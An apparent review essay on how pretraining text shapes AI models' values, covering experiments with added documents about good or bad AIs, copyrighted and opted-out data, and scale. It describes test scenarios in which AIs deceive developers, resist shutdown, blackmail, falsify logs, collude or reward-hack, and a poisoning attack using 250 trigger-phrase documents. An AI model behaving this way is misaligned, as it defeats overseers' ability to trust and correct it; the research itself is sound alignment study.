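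The test had 4,174 questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from blog posts, podcast transcripts and a textbook on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI designing its own successor can make the new model faithful to the developers' goals, or make it loyal to the AI's own preferences while appearing to follow the developers' specification. The bad option always offers something that would appeal to an AI with its own goals, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown.

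The added documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, those based on articles and podcasts, with roughly 2,800 documents of each kind for every question. The researchers wrote none for the 1,503 textbook questions, to see whether the effect would carry over. This is how often each model chose the misaligned option:

| Pretraining text | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, article questions |
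|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% | 13% |

Adding the good examples helped far more than filtering, and it worked just as well on the textbook questions. Doing both brought the base model down to 4%, but after post-training that model was no better than the one trained with the good examples alone. In practice, then, a developer could leave the existing text about AI in the training data.

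The 45% scored by the model trained on ordinary text may reflect indecision more than any leaning towards bad behaviour. The researchers asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50%. This model was also the most inclined to choose an option by its position. The 9% is much too low for a model that is guessing.

Post-training consisted of 2.15 million example conversations followed by about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers, both from Ai2's recipe for Olmo 3. It narrowed the gap between the best model and the ordinary one from 36 percentage points to 22. The best model got slightly worse. Tice and colleagues attribute this to safety examples that dealt with misuse by people, such as requests for dangerous information, and barely covered deception or power-seeking by the AI itself.

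After post-training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs chose the misaligned option 27% of the time, compared with 35% for the ordinary model. This fits the 4chan result, in which training on toxic text made toxicity easier to suppress. But the improvement depended on timing. When the researchers added the bad examples only at the end of base-model training, the finished models chose the misaligned option about 45% of the time.

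The good examples had little effect on the broad personality traits the researchers measured. They also didn't prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in general. Average scores on seven tests of ability fell from 49% to 45%, with the biggest drops in science questions and everyday physical reasoning. The researchers suspect that part of the drop comes from the altered order of the training data.

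Answering multiple-choice questions is also very different from the work AI systems do in practice. The model picks one of two labelled options in a single step, with no tools and no opportunity to deceive anyone. Tice and colleagues acknowledge this and say their models were too weak for more realistic tests. They trained each version only once, so some of the smaller gaps in the table could be chance. Their post-training included no reinforcement learning, which the leading companies now use heavily.

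Their own comparison with other models gives another reason for caution. Olmo 2 7B, a model of about the same size trained without the added documents, chose the misaligned option 17% of the time. When the prompt first told it to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rate fell to 8%, slightly better than the 9% for the best of the four models with the same prompt. Ai2 had trained Olmo 2 on far more text, so the added documents may have made up for weaknesses that more thorough training would have fixed anyway. OpenAI's mostly negative results with the same documents also support this interpretation.

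### When to add the text

Tice and colleagues also tried adding the good examples later. One version got them only in midtraining, and another got them after midtraining, in an extra billion tokens of training, half of them from the new documents.

| When the model saw the good examples | Tokens of added text | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9% | 13% |
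| Midtraining only | 500 million | 6% | 24% |
| At the very end | 500 million | 1% | 15% |

The base models improved more when the documents were added later in training. After post-training, the version trained on the documents at the very end kept about nine-tenths of its improvement, with a tenth of the added text. The midtraining version kept only about half, or four-fifths if the prompt included an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. Nobody has explained why the midtraining version did worst, and the result might be due to chance because each version was trained only once.

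Adding the documents at the end of training is attractive for a small research group because an extra billion tokens is about a five-hundredth of a full run. The group could try dozens of document sets for the price of training one model from scratch.

Minder and colleagues got a different answer when they trained on moral reflections. They trained models with three billion parameters on 500 billion tokens from Dolma 3 and used SafeLM's classifier to find harmful documents. A language model followed a written set of principles to write a reflection, averaging 53 tokens, for each harmful document and for an equal amount of harmless text. One model was trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, and another was trained on the same reflections during midtraining.

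The early version followed the principles more closely. It also did better on moral dilemmas that the training never covered, such as whether to report faked results in the trial of a life-saving drug. It put truthfulness and justice first, whereas the late version, like the models trained without reflections, favoured learning and creativity. On risky choices in these dilemmas, the late version was no better than an ordinary model. The advantage of starting early grew from about 4 percentage points in a smaller model (1.7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens) to 19 points in the larger one.

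The model trained on reflections during midtraining resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, at least as well as the model trained on them early. Minder and colleagues suggest that more recent training on reflections strengthens a model's tendency to refuse.

The most likely way to reconcile the two studies is that late text teaches a model how to act in situations close to those in the text, while early text has a wider influence. Tice and colleagues wrote thousands of documents for each of their test situations. Even the textbook questions, which had no documents of their own, came from the same model in the same format and covered many of the same dangers. Minder and colleagues tested their models on dilemmas much further from the training text. A fair comparison would add both kinds of text to the same corpus at the same points and use both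 tests. All the materials for this are public.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, a follow-up by the *Safety Pretraining* team, compares starting interventions at 0%, 20% and 60% of the way through pretraining. When the model generated text in the usual way, it was often most robust if interventions began between 20% and 60%, after an initial phase on safe text alone. When software steered the model away from unsafe continuations, starting from the beginning worked better. The best time to start may therefore depend on how people will use the model.

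The effect of timing also depends on post-training. Minder and colleagues found that their reflections helped less when they replaced their own post-training answers, which included similar reflections, with the original answers to the same prompts. Li and colleagues' test of verdicts in pretraining alone failed. Together, these results suggest that models need post-training to connect values from pretraining to the assistant. Open post-training data that fits the added text may therefore matter as much as the pretraining corpus.

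### How easily later training overrides it

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which late-added text stops working. They used open-weight base models with up to about 110 billion parameters, compared with 6.9 billion in Tice and colleagues' experiments. They invented a setting in which the model sends out trading ships, then trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules and others on documents about dispatchers who simply maximise profit.

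All the models were then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive lead to the same choice. In the final test, the two conflicted. A model trained earlier on 190 million tokens about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and one trained earlier on documents about profit chose profit 92% of the time. So the documents determined what the model learned from the ambiguous examples.

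Then the researchers changed 164 of the practice examples, 2% of the total, so that following the charter was the wrong answer. The charter model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, its answers still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before, so someone who only talked to it would not have noticed the change.

The documents also had a limited effect on rules that the model had never practised. In another experiment, the practice examples covered five of the charter's seven clauses. The largest model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had read unrelated text. For a smaller model, with 27 billion parameters, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains were smaller still when the documents described those two clauses in general terms instead of giving worked examples. Reinforcement learning also weakened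 the effect. In one test, the charter documents made a difference of 34 percentage points after practice on example answers, but only 8 after reinforcement learning.

This is a harsh test in some ways. The charter is invented, so nothing in the model's original pretraining supports it, whereas honesty and kindness appear all over the web. The contrary examples were also as clear as the researchers could make them. But companies train their models on vast numbers of tasks, and a reward that occasionally favours cheating could have the same effect as those 164 examples. Baines and colleagues conclude that the public evidence doesn't yet show that this kind of training can make up for serious gaps in post-training. They didn't test adding text from the start of pretraining, which Minder and colleagues' results suggest might have a longer-lasting effect.

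### Where the added text came from

Almost none of the text that these groups added needed a licence, and publishers could not have stopped the groups from generating it by blocking crawlers. Tice and colleagues generated nearly 15 million documents, about 11 billion tokens, with six language models. Four were open-weight models, including two versions of Olmo, and the other two were small commercial models from OpenAI and Google. Llama wrote SafeLM's rewritten pages, and a Qwen model wrote the moral reflections.

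Rewriting still depends on the original pages, which SafeLM's team took from FineWeb. The team has released the rewritten text, so other groups don't have to repeat the work, but the copyright status of the original pages remains uncertain.

Human writing played a small part in one experiment. Tice and colleagues tried 880 million tokens of public-domain fiction that a model had rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which the hero has a loyal AI companion. They also tried original stories that a group called Hyperstition had put together about a virtuous being with an invented name. Neither worked nearly as well as the documents written for the test situations. Tice and colleagues note that most of the words in fiction go to plot and scenery, and that these stories seldom involved the high-stakes choices in the test questions. The comparison therefore doesn't settle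 whether better or more relevant fiction would help.

Every group, however, also needed billions of tokens of ordinary text, and got them from a public corpus. Tice and colleagues thank EleutherAI, Zyphra, Ai2 and Hugging Face by name, and write that without such contributions their paper "would not have materialised".

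## Does the restricted text change how a model behaves?

If models turned out the same with or without restricted text, researchers would lose little by not having it. Several groups have trained models with and without it. They found differences in ability that were small or limited to particular areas, mostly medicine and a language with little open text, but they hardly examined the models' values. Studies that trace a model's social or political behaviour to its training sources have used corpora that anyone can download.

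### Models trained only on openly licensed text

To test the Common Pile's quality, EleutherAI trained otherwise identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each of seven corpora. The Comma dataset, a filtered and rebalanced version of the Common Pile, beat three other corpora that aim for open licences on every test, and beat the Pile on all but two. FineWeb did best on most tests. The Comma dataset won on MMLU and ARC, a set of school science questions, but was clearly behind on everyday common sense, such as guessing how an ordinary scene continues (HellaSwag) or how to do a simple physical task (PIQA).

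EleutherAI then trained two seven-billion-parameter models, Comma v0.1-1T on one trillion tokens and Comma v0.1-2T on two trillion, and compared them with models of the same size trained on the same amount of unlicensed text. Comma v0.1-1T beat the comparison models on more than half the tests and was well ahead on code, but it was again behind on HellaSwag and PIQA. Comma v0.1-2T roughly matched Llama 2, even though EleutherAI had to repeat some text up to 16 times to reach two trillion tokens. The comparison models date from 2023 and early 2024. Qwen3 8B, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most tests, and nobody could assemble that much openly licensed text.

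EleutherAI attributes the remaining gap to the size of the starting pool. FineWeb's makers had far more pages to choose from, so they could filter more strictly. On this view, unlicensed text is not inherently better, and the gap should close as the supply of open text grows.

That may be right, but EleutherAI didn't test it, and its paper also suggests a second explanation. HellaSwag scores depend heavily on personal blogs and text about hobbies and sports, and the Common Pile has little of any of these. Adding more patents and court opinions wouldn't help with that. One could separate the two explanations by shrinking FineWeb's pool to the size of the Common Pile before filtering it.

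Either way, the gap disadvantages only groups that limit themselves to openly licensed text. It isn't evidence about paywalled or withdrawn text, because FineWeb mostly lacks that text too.

### What honouring opt-outs costs

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured the effect of respecting crawler blocks, including those that websites added after Common Crawl had collected their pages. They removed the sites whose robots.txt files blocked AI crawlers in January 2025 from FineWeb-Edu, which reduced its tokens by 8%. The sites that lost the most pages were mainly about news, science and health.

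They trained one model on the full corpus and one on the reduced corpus, each with 1.5 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens. Across ten standard tests, the full-corpus model averaged 42.5% and the reduced-corpus model 42.8%. The reduced-corpus model led only because of one test, Winogrande, where the full-corpus model scored close to chance. On the other nine, the full-corpus model was ahead by about 0.3 points, and neither difference means much.

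Next they removed 1,158 news publishers, which took out roughly another 4% of the tokens. Again almost nothing changed, even on questions about politics and about facts that change over time.

News seems to matter so little partly because other sites copy it. Fan and colleagues searched both corpora for runs of 50 words or word pieces that also appear on the New York Times website. They found matches in 0.354% of documents in the full corpus and in 0.267% after the removals, often because another site had republished the article. So their experiment shows what happens when publishers block crawlers, which is less drastic than removing every copy of the articles.

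The model trained on the reduced corpus was worse at recalling facts that appear in tables and lists, and was more easily misled by deliberately altered facts. It scored 27.5% on questions written from New York Times articles, compared with 28.9% for the model trained on the full corpus.

The clearest loss from leaving out blocked sites was in medicine. Fan and colleagues took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without those sites and trained it on 100 billion more. Adding the blocked medical pages at this stage raised its score on questions from biomedical papers from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on a set of health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. In a much shorter run, the same pages made no clear difference. Adding blocked news didn't help with questions based on Reuters articles in either run.

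The choice of corpus limits what the experiment can show about values. FineWeb-Edu holds only educational pages, so it probably lacked most fiction, gossip and argument before the comparison started. Of the ten tests, only SocialIQA measured social understanding. It asks about everyday situations, such as how someone will feel after a friend lets them down. The full-corpus model scored 40.4% on it and the reduced-corpus model 41.5%.

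### The Norwegian experiment

A Norwegian experiment is the most direct test of how books and newspapers affect a model, because the researchers had access to the copyrighted text itself. In late 2023, Norwegian publishers asked the government for compensation if AI developers used their work, and the culture ministry told the National Library to find out what the work was worth. The library has digitised almost every book in Norwegian and about 85% of the newspapers ever published in the country. With the publishers' consent, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) trained 17 seven-billion-parameter models on different parts of the collection for *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*.

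Their "base" corpus had 40 billion words of web pages, government reports, code and out-of-copyright works. The "extended" corpus had 82 billion, including about 26 billion from copyrighted books and newspapers. They trained a model from scratch on each, for the same number of steps. They also gave the base model 10,000 more steps on particular kinds of copyrighted text. Here is how the models compared with the base model across 28 Norwegian tasks:

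| Copyrighted text in training | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Everything (extended corpus, from scratch) | +6.73% |
| Non-fiction books and newspapers | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | +6.37% |
| Books originally in Norwegian, and newspapers | +5.51% |
| Non-fiction books | +3.22% |
| Fiction books | −1.40% |

These effects are much larger than those Fan and colleagues found, probably in part because the open web has far less Norwegian than English text to replace what is removed. Copyrighted works supplied nearly a third of the words in the extended corpus, while blocked sites supplied 8% of an English corpus that had plenty of other text on the same subjects.

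The gains may not all come from copyrighted text, though. The extended corpus also had about 16 billion more words of other material, mainly because the researchers added foreign-language text to keep the proportions between languages the same. The base model saw its smaller corpus three times over, while the extended model saw its corpus only twice. And no model got 10,000 extra steps on the base corpus alone, so some of the benefit of newspapers could simply be the benefit of more training. (This makes the result for fiction more striking, since that model also had the extra training and still got worse.)

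The advantage nearly vanished when de la Rosa and colleagues started from Mistral 7B, an open-weight model trained mostly on English, instead of from scratch. Perhaps a model that has already seen enough text gains little from more, or perhaps Mistral's makers had already used similar books and newspapers. The researchers couldn't tell which because the company hasn't disclosed its training data, and they wrote that they should have used a fully open model such as Olmo. Training on about 5,000 example instructions also reduced the advantage.

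The tasks included some on social bias and common misconceptions, which are closer to values than translation or grammar are. The results on this group of tasks are mostly inconclusive. Among the models trained from scratch, the one trained with copyrighted text ranked higher. For the two that began as Mistral, the paper ranks the model without copyrighted text first but names the other as the leader in its discussion.

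Fiction's one benefit was that the model wrote more varied text. De la Rosa and colleagues suspect that their tasks were unsuited to measuring the effects of fiction, and they call for tests of creative writing and plot comprehension. None of the tasks measured whether a model trained on the 117,000 works of fiction was kinder or more honest than one trained without them.

### Tracing social reasoning to its sources

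*Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) estimates the influence of different kinds of training text on a finished model, the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3, instead of retraining a model without each kind. The Georgia Tech-led study needed a model whose training documents were public. According to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack*, such studies had mostly taken place inside large companies.

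The method compares directions of change. Training on a document $d$ would push the model's parameters in some direction $g_d$, and training on a test question with the model's answer would push them in a direction $g_q$. After some rescaling, the influence of the document is roughly

$$g_d \cdot g_q,$$

which is positive when learning the document would also make that answer more likely. Scores for single documents are very noisy. Matlin and colleagues therefore sorted Dolma 3 into 576 categories (24 topics, each in 24 formats), sampled up to 10,000 documents from each, and averaged. The sample came to 5.68 million documents.

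They did this for SocialIQA and for three other tests, which covered science reasoning, scientific knowledge and knowledge of the social sciences. The three other tests, including the one on social sciences, relied on similar categories, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.86. SocialIQA's correlation with them was never above 0.22. It relied more on pages about literature and social life, and on customer-support exchanges, FAQs and question-and-answer forums, while the others relied more on technical documentation.

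The category with the most influence on SocialIQA is customer-support text about literature. Its documents average 245 words, contain a lot of dialogue, and often use "I" and "you". This category had a negative influence on the other three tests.

Matlin and colleagues then tested whether the scores had identified text that affected the model's performance. For each topic, they made the model unlearn the 200 most influential documents and compared the damage with that from unlearning 1,000 random documents on the same topic. Unlearning the influential documents reduced performance on SocialIQA more, by a median of 1.6 percentage points. The extra damage was 0.2 points or less on the two knowledge tests, and unlearning the random documents was slightly more damaging to science reasoning. According to HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), the project's data page, the team repeated this test on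 Comma v0.1-2T and on a model trained on DCLM. The selective damage to social reasoning appeared in those models too, but the categories responsible for it differed between corpora.

The influence scores are less reliable elsewhere. In another test, which required the model to recognise hints and social blunders, unlearning text about social life lowered its accuracy by 24 points, while unlearning text about science lowered it by less than one. Yet the influence scores ranked social life only in the middle of the 24 topics, so anyone using them to decide which text to protect would have missed the topic that mattered most.

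### Political leanings

Researchers comparing a model's opinions with those in its training text have most often studied politics. In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025) asked eight models about 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion and voting rights. They used a public search tool to find relevant documents in five open corpora, such as 206 documents in Dolma for a case on lethal injection, and had Llama 3 70B rate how far each document supported the court's decision. The models' views followed those in the corpora and had no strong correlation with those of surveyed Americans. But only the two Olmo models had definitely trained on the corpus that Xu and colleagues matched them with, and for the other six, the corpora were at best an approximation of the training data.

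Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, avoided that problem by choosing three model families whose published training data barely overlaps: Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They sampled between 175,000 and 474,000 documents from each main pretraining corpus and had language models classify them. Only about 5% were politically engaged. Of those, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.77 to 1 in Dolma 3, 2.27 to 1 in RefinedWeb and 2.55 to 1 in the Pile. The example conversations used in Olmo 3's post-training had fewer political documents, but the left-leaning ones outnumbered the right-leaning ones by more than six to one.

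They then compared the balance of opinion in the documents on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, with the models' responses to 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. The average correlation was 0.88. It was 0.92 for the Olmo 3 base model, so the leaning was there before post-training, which seems to have made it stronger on some issues.

The 0.88 is limited evidence, because each correlation rests on eight issues and Ceron and colleagues say they haven't shown cause and effect. The corpora also correlate with one another even more closely (0.96 on average) than the models do with their corpora. The Pile would therefore probably predict Olmo 3's opinions almost as well as Dolma 3 does, although Olmo 3 never trained on the Pile. The correlation also can't show which documents in a corpus a model got its views from.

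That agreement between corpora is still useful evidence about restricted text. The Pile is less than a third web pages and RefinedWeb is all web pages, yet they lean the same way on every issue. If such different mixtures have much the same political leanings, losing a few hundred newspapers might not change a model's overall leaning by much. The loss could still matter on a particular issue, since the Pile and RefinedWeb both differed noticeably from Dolma 3 on economic and foreign policy.

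Books might have a larger effect. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) compared older models trained largely on books with newer ones trained on web text. It suggests that the newer models may be more socially liberal because modern web pages are more liberal than older books. This explanation is a guess, because the newer models also differed in size and design, and some were trained on human feedback.

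### Fiction, forums and values

Novels and forum posts are among the texts most likely to be restricted, and they are full of people explaining themselves, quarrelling and making up. They may therefore matter more for a model's values than its test scores suggest. The Norwegian result is consistent with this, because the tests on which fiction did badly were poor at detecting what fiction might teach. Matlin and colleagues' results give it some support, since literature and forums helped with social reasoning but did little for the other tests.

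The details are less favourable. Matlin and colleagues found that literature mattered as a topic, but that creative writing as a format was close to neutral. Half of the 20 categories that helped most with SocialIQA were conversational, and the other half were long explanatory texts such as manuals. Across a dozen tests of social and moral understanding, the most consistent support came from documentation about politics and law, legal notices and academic writing. (Those categories helped with science questions too, so they may just be good general training text.)

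Comma v0.1-2T is a stronger counterexample. It did especially well on SocialIQA for a model of its size and training budget, although its training data included no Reddit and almost no modern novels. It learned from other conversations, including Stack Exchange answers, discussions between programmers and transcripts of YouTube videos. Together with Matlin and colleagues' finding that the useful categories change from corpus to corpus, this suggests that a model can learn social reasoning from whatever conversation is available.

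Social reasoning is also distinct from good values, and a corpus could improve either one without affecting the other. A model could answer every SocialIQA question correctly and still lie to its users. The closest thing to a test of whether fiction affects a model's conduct is Tice and colleagues' trial of rewritten classics, which was inconclusive.

So restricted fiction and forum text may shape a model's values, but this is almost untested. None of the groups that trained models with and without such text measured deception, power-seeking or willingness to cause harm, or checked whether any difference in values survived full post-training. The Norwegian models would be ideal for this, because some of them differ only in whether they were trained on fiction, newspapers or non-fiction at the end of training. De la Rosa and colleagues never intended to release the models trained on copyrighted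 works. They planned to release the base models, but after seeing the results some rights-holders objected to how the project had interpreted their agreements, and the researchers had to publish substitutes trained without about a billion words of newspaper text. The substitutes performed as well as the originals. An outside group could test the substitutes with Tice and colleagues' questions, but couldn't compare the answers with those of the models trained on novels, which are still private.

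## Do results from open corpora hold for frontier models?

The closest thing to a direct check had discouraging results. In March 2026, OpenAI trained a much stronger model on the documents about AIs that Tice and colleagues had published. This changed the model's answers to the questions the documents had been written for, but had little consistent effect in chat or in tests of autonomous work. Proprietary training data could be the reason, but so could several other factors, and the experiment wasn't designed to distinguish between them.

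### OpenAI's three runs

The team took a model that had finished ordinary pretraining, about the size of o4-mini (a small reasoning model from 2025), and made three versions. They trained one on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well, and another on the same number of documents in which an AI acts badly. They skipped this step for the third. In one of the good documents, an AI called Astra reviews code from a companion AI and chooses honesty over deception. In one of the bad ones, an AI monitor spots a security flaw and keeps quiet.

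All three models then went through the same post-training, first on example answers and then with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning problems. OpenAI left out safety training because it might have hidden or exaggerated the documents' effect. That makes the comparison cleaner, but the finished models were not much like anything the company would release. All three did about equally well on hard science questions and competitive programming, so differences in ability don't explain the results.

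On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the model trained on good documents scored best, the one trained on bad documents scored worst, and the third fell in between, as expected. The gaps were smaller than in the original experiment, and all three models chose the aligned option much more often. On the textbook questions, the gaps were even smaller. During reinforcement learning, the score of the model trained on bad documents rose and then fell back, while the other two stayed level or slipped a little.

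OpenAI then ran seven chat tests. One checked whether answers complied with the company's published rules for its models. In another, the models continued real ChatGPT conversations, stripped of identifying details, that reliably drew out deception, and a separate model checked their reasoning for signs of it. The models trained on good and bad documents scored similarly on five of the seven tests. The model trained on good documents did better than the other in a blackmail scenario but worse on a set of difficult dilemmas about human well-being.

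Oddly, both models scored at least as well on every chat test as the one trained without either kind of document. OpenAI guesses that training on stories about AI failures, whether or not they end well, makes those failures more salient to the model and helps it learn good behaviour from later training. This would fit Kenneth Li's 4chan experiments. Some of the differences in score may also be chance, since there was only one run of each kind.

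The team tested autonomous work with scenarios in which a model could secretly break rules or deliberately underperform, and with coding tasks that are impossible to pass without cheating. The model trained on good documents did best on tests of falsifying logs and colluding with another AI, and worst on a test of checking a long document. The three models' average scores across all the tests did not differ significantly.

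### What else differed

The original experiment and OpenAI's repeat had little in common apart from the documents and the questions:

| | Original | OpenAI's repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 6.9 billion parameters | similar to o4-mini, whose size is secret |
| Underlying text | 550 billion tokens, mostly DCLM | OpenAI's own, undisclosed |
| Added documents | 500 million to 5.5 billion tokens | 340 million tokens |
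| When added | throughout, in midtraining or at the very end | after pretraining |
| Other text alongside | yes | none |
| Post-training | conversations and pairs of answers, some about safety | example answers and reinforcement learning, none about safety |
| Answers to the questions | immediate | after reasoning |

OpenAI's runs differed from one another only in the added documents, so they are good evidence of what those documents did in that one pipeline. But everything else in the table changed between the original and OpenAI's runs, so it is hard to tell why the results differed.

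Reinforcement learning is the only factor the team could partly observe, because they tested the models at several points during it. Scores on every chat test except blackmail improved as it continued, regardless of which documents a model was trained on. OpenAI concludes that, outside the original questions, additional reinforcement learning mattered more than the documents. However, this doesn't show that reinforcement learning erased an earlier effect.

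The two groups agree on the direction of the effect for the questions they both used. But the effect may never have extended to autonomous work, even in Tice and colleagues' small models, which were too weak for realistic tests of it. The original documents also failed to prevent emergent misalignment, which is a hint that their influence was fairly narrow from the start.

OpenAI suggests other possible explanations: 340 million tokens may be too few, documents about a model's rules or examples of reasoning about them might work better than fictional scenarios, and adding text earlier might have a more lasting effect. Minder and colleagues' results with moral reflections support the last of these. It may also matter that OpenAI trained its model on no other text at that stage, whereas Baines and colleagues mixed their documents half and half with ordinary text, as researchers commonly do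 to stop a model from forgetting what it already knows.

### The gap in scale

A standard estimate of the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model is

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to predict each token, and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. For one of Tice and colleagues' models, the estimate is

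$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^{9}) \times (550 \times 10^{9}) \approx 2.3 \times 10^{22}.$$

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. That limit is about 4,400 times the compute needed to train a model with about 7 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. If a developer reached it by increasing parameters and training text by the same factor, each would grow 66-fold, to about 460 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens.

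The real gap could be smaller or larger. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that many of the models used "considerably less", and notes that the count includes post-training. A reply to that post points out that "most" does not rule out the largest models having used more. Including post-training in the original experiment's count would change little, because its example conversations came to about 4 billion tokens, under 1% of the total.

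The gap in ability between frontier and open models is probably wider than the gap in computing power. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said much of the recent gain in capabilities came from better algorithms, not only from more computing power. A company may therefore get much more capability from the same computing power than a simple open training recipe does.

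A researcher who only wants to add text late in training can start from a model much closer to the frontier. By the same formula, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train, which is 48 times as many as the models in the original experiment and about one-ninetieth of $10^{26}$.

### Do small models predict larger ones?

Developers routinely choose training data by trying it on small models, and for ordinary skills this works fairly well. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested the practice at Ai2 in *DataDecide*. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 versions of open corpora, with three runs of each combination (some of which they stopped early). In about 80% of all pairs of corpora, the one that looked better in 150-million-parameter models was also better at 1 billion parameters, compared with the 50%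 expected from guessing. Eight methods that fitted a curve to results from several sizes and extended it were no more accurate for the same amount of computing.

The accuracy of the predictions depended heavily on the test. Very small models were enough to predict results on easy science questions, but results on SocialIQA, the test of social understanding, were hard to predict with models of any size. Predictions often improved when they used the probability a model gave to the correct answer instead of the number of answers it got right. Alignment researchers could try the same measure, because a small model might give the honest option slightly more probability long before it reliably picks that option.

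None of these tests measured values, and the range of sizes was modest. Training text grew in proportion to model size, so going from 150 million to a billion parameters took about 44 times as much computing. The ratio between $10^{26}$ operations and the computing used for Tice and colleagues' models is a hundred times larger than that. But Magnusson and colleagues have released their models, so anyone can run new tests on them cheaply. Two of the corpora differ only in whether they include Reddit, so comparing the models trained on them would allow at least a small test of whether forum text affects a model's values.

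Other research examines how the amount of text needed to change a model varies with the model's size. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker would need to control a fixed share of a corpus or a fixed number of documents. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents in which gibberish follows a trigger phrase. A successfully poisoned model writes gibberish after the phrase and otherwise behaves normally.

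One hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models are trained on more clean text, which should dilute the poison, but also learn more from each example.

Values may not work the same way, because the web is full of conflicting ideas about how AIs behave, whereas nothing else in a corpus contradicts what a model learns about a made-up trigger phrase. If values did work the same way, documents about well-behaved AIs would be as effective in a commercial model as in a small one, and scale could not explain OpenAI's result. In a related experiment, even a trigger that made a model switch from English to German slowly lost its effect as training continued on clean text. Training the 13-billion-parameter model also took only about $2.0 \times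 10^{22}$ operations, slightly fewer than one of Tice and colleagues' models, so the evidence does not extend to the scale of commercial models.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports a similar difference between teaching a model something new and changing what it already believes. Jose and Stastny midtrained models on documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task to get a reward) as acceptable, hoping that a model that later learned to cheat would not conclude that it was a bad AI in general. The models did speak more favourably of cheating, but they still became broadly misaligned once reinforcement learning had taught them to cheat. Telling the model during reinforcement learning that cheating was allowed prevented this. Jose and Stastny conclude that training on documents can predictably create new associations but does not easily override old ones,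 such as the link between cheating and being bad.

### The same method at several sizes

Few groups have repeated an alignment experiment at several model sizes, and their results show no simple trend. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026), researchers midtrained Nvidia's Nemotron models on documents saying that AIs misbehave only in a "quarantine" setting, marked by a newly invented token. They then fine-tuned the models on dangerous advice inside that setting. Outside it, the 120-billion-parameter model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model with the same fine-tuning and prompts but no midtraining.

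The benefit did not reliably appear in models with 30 billion or 550 billion parameters. Since the method was unreliable both below and above the size at which it worked, size alone is unlikely to explain this, and the researchers suspect the training settings. A single failure in a large model, such as OpenAI's, could have a similar cause.

Experiments on small models can also miss an effect. Baines and colleagues found that even 50 million tokens of their charter documents had no effect on the behaviour of a four-billion-parameter model, while larger models did learn to follow the charter. A university group that could afford only the small model might have concluded that the method was useless.

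### A better result at Anthropic

This sort of training can affect commercial models, and it does not always need much text. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude models on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, the principles that Anthropic wants it to follow. The rate of blackmail in their test scenario fell from 65% to 19%. In another experiment, 14 million tokens of stories significantly reduced misbehaviour, whereas OpenAI had used more than 20 times as much text.

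The improvement also lasted through reinforcement learning in a Claude Haiku-class model, Anthropic's smallest class. But that training used tasks meant to make the model less harmful, whereas OpenAI's used mathematics, code and reasoning. Anthropic's documents also contained more about the reasons behind good behaviour and about Claude's character. Either difference might explain the better result. The two companies' results do agree on the blackmail scenario, which OpenAI adapted. It was the only chat test on which OpenAI's good documents clearly led to better results than its bad ones.

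Anthropic's evidence is also limited because the company was testing its own product. Kutasov and colleagues say that they lack systematic evidence about how the methods scale and that the results may depend on details of Anthropic's training.

### Is the private corpus to blame?

OpenAI used the same underlying text in all three runs, so comparing them can't show whether that text weakened the effect. It is plausible that it did. Compared with DCLM, a company's corpus may contain far more writing from recent years about chatbots that do as people ask. A model that already predicts that AI assistants will behave well has less to gain from more good examples, which would fit the high scores of all three models on the original questions.

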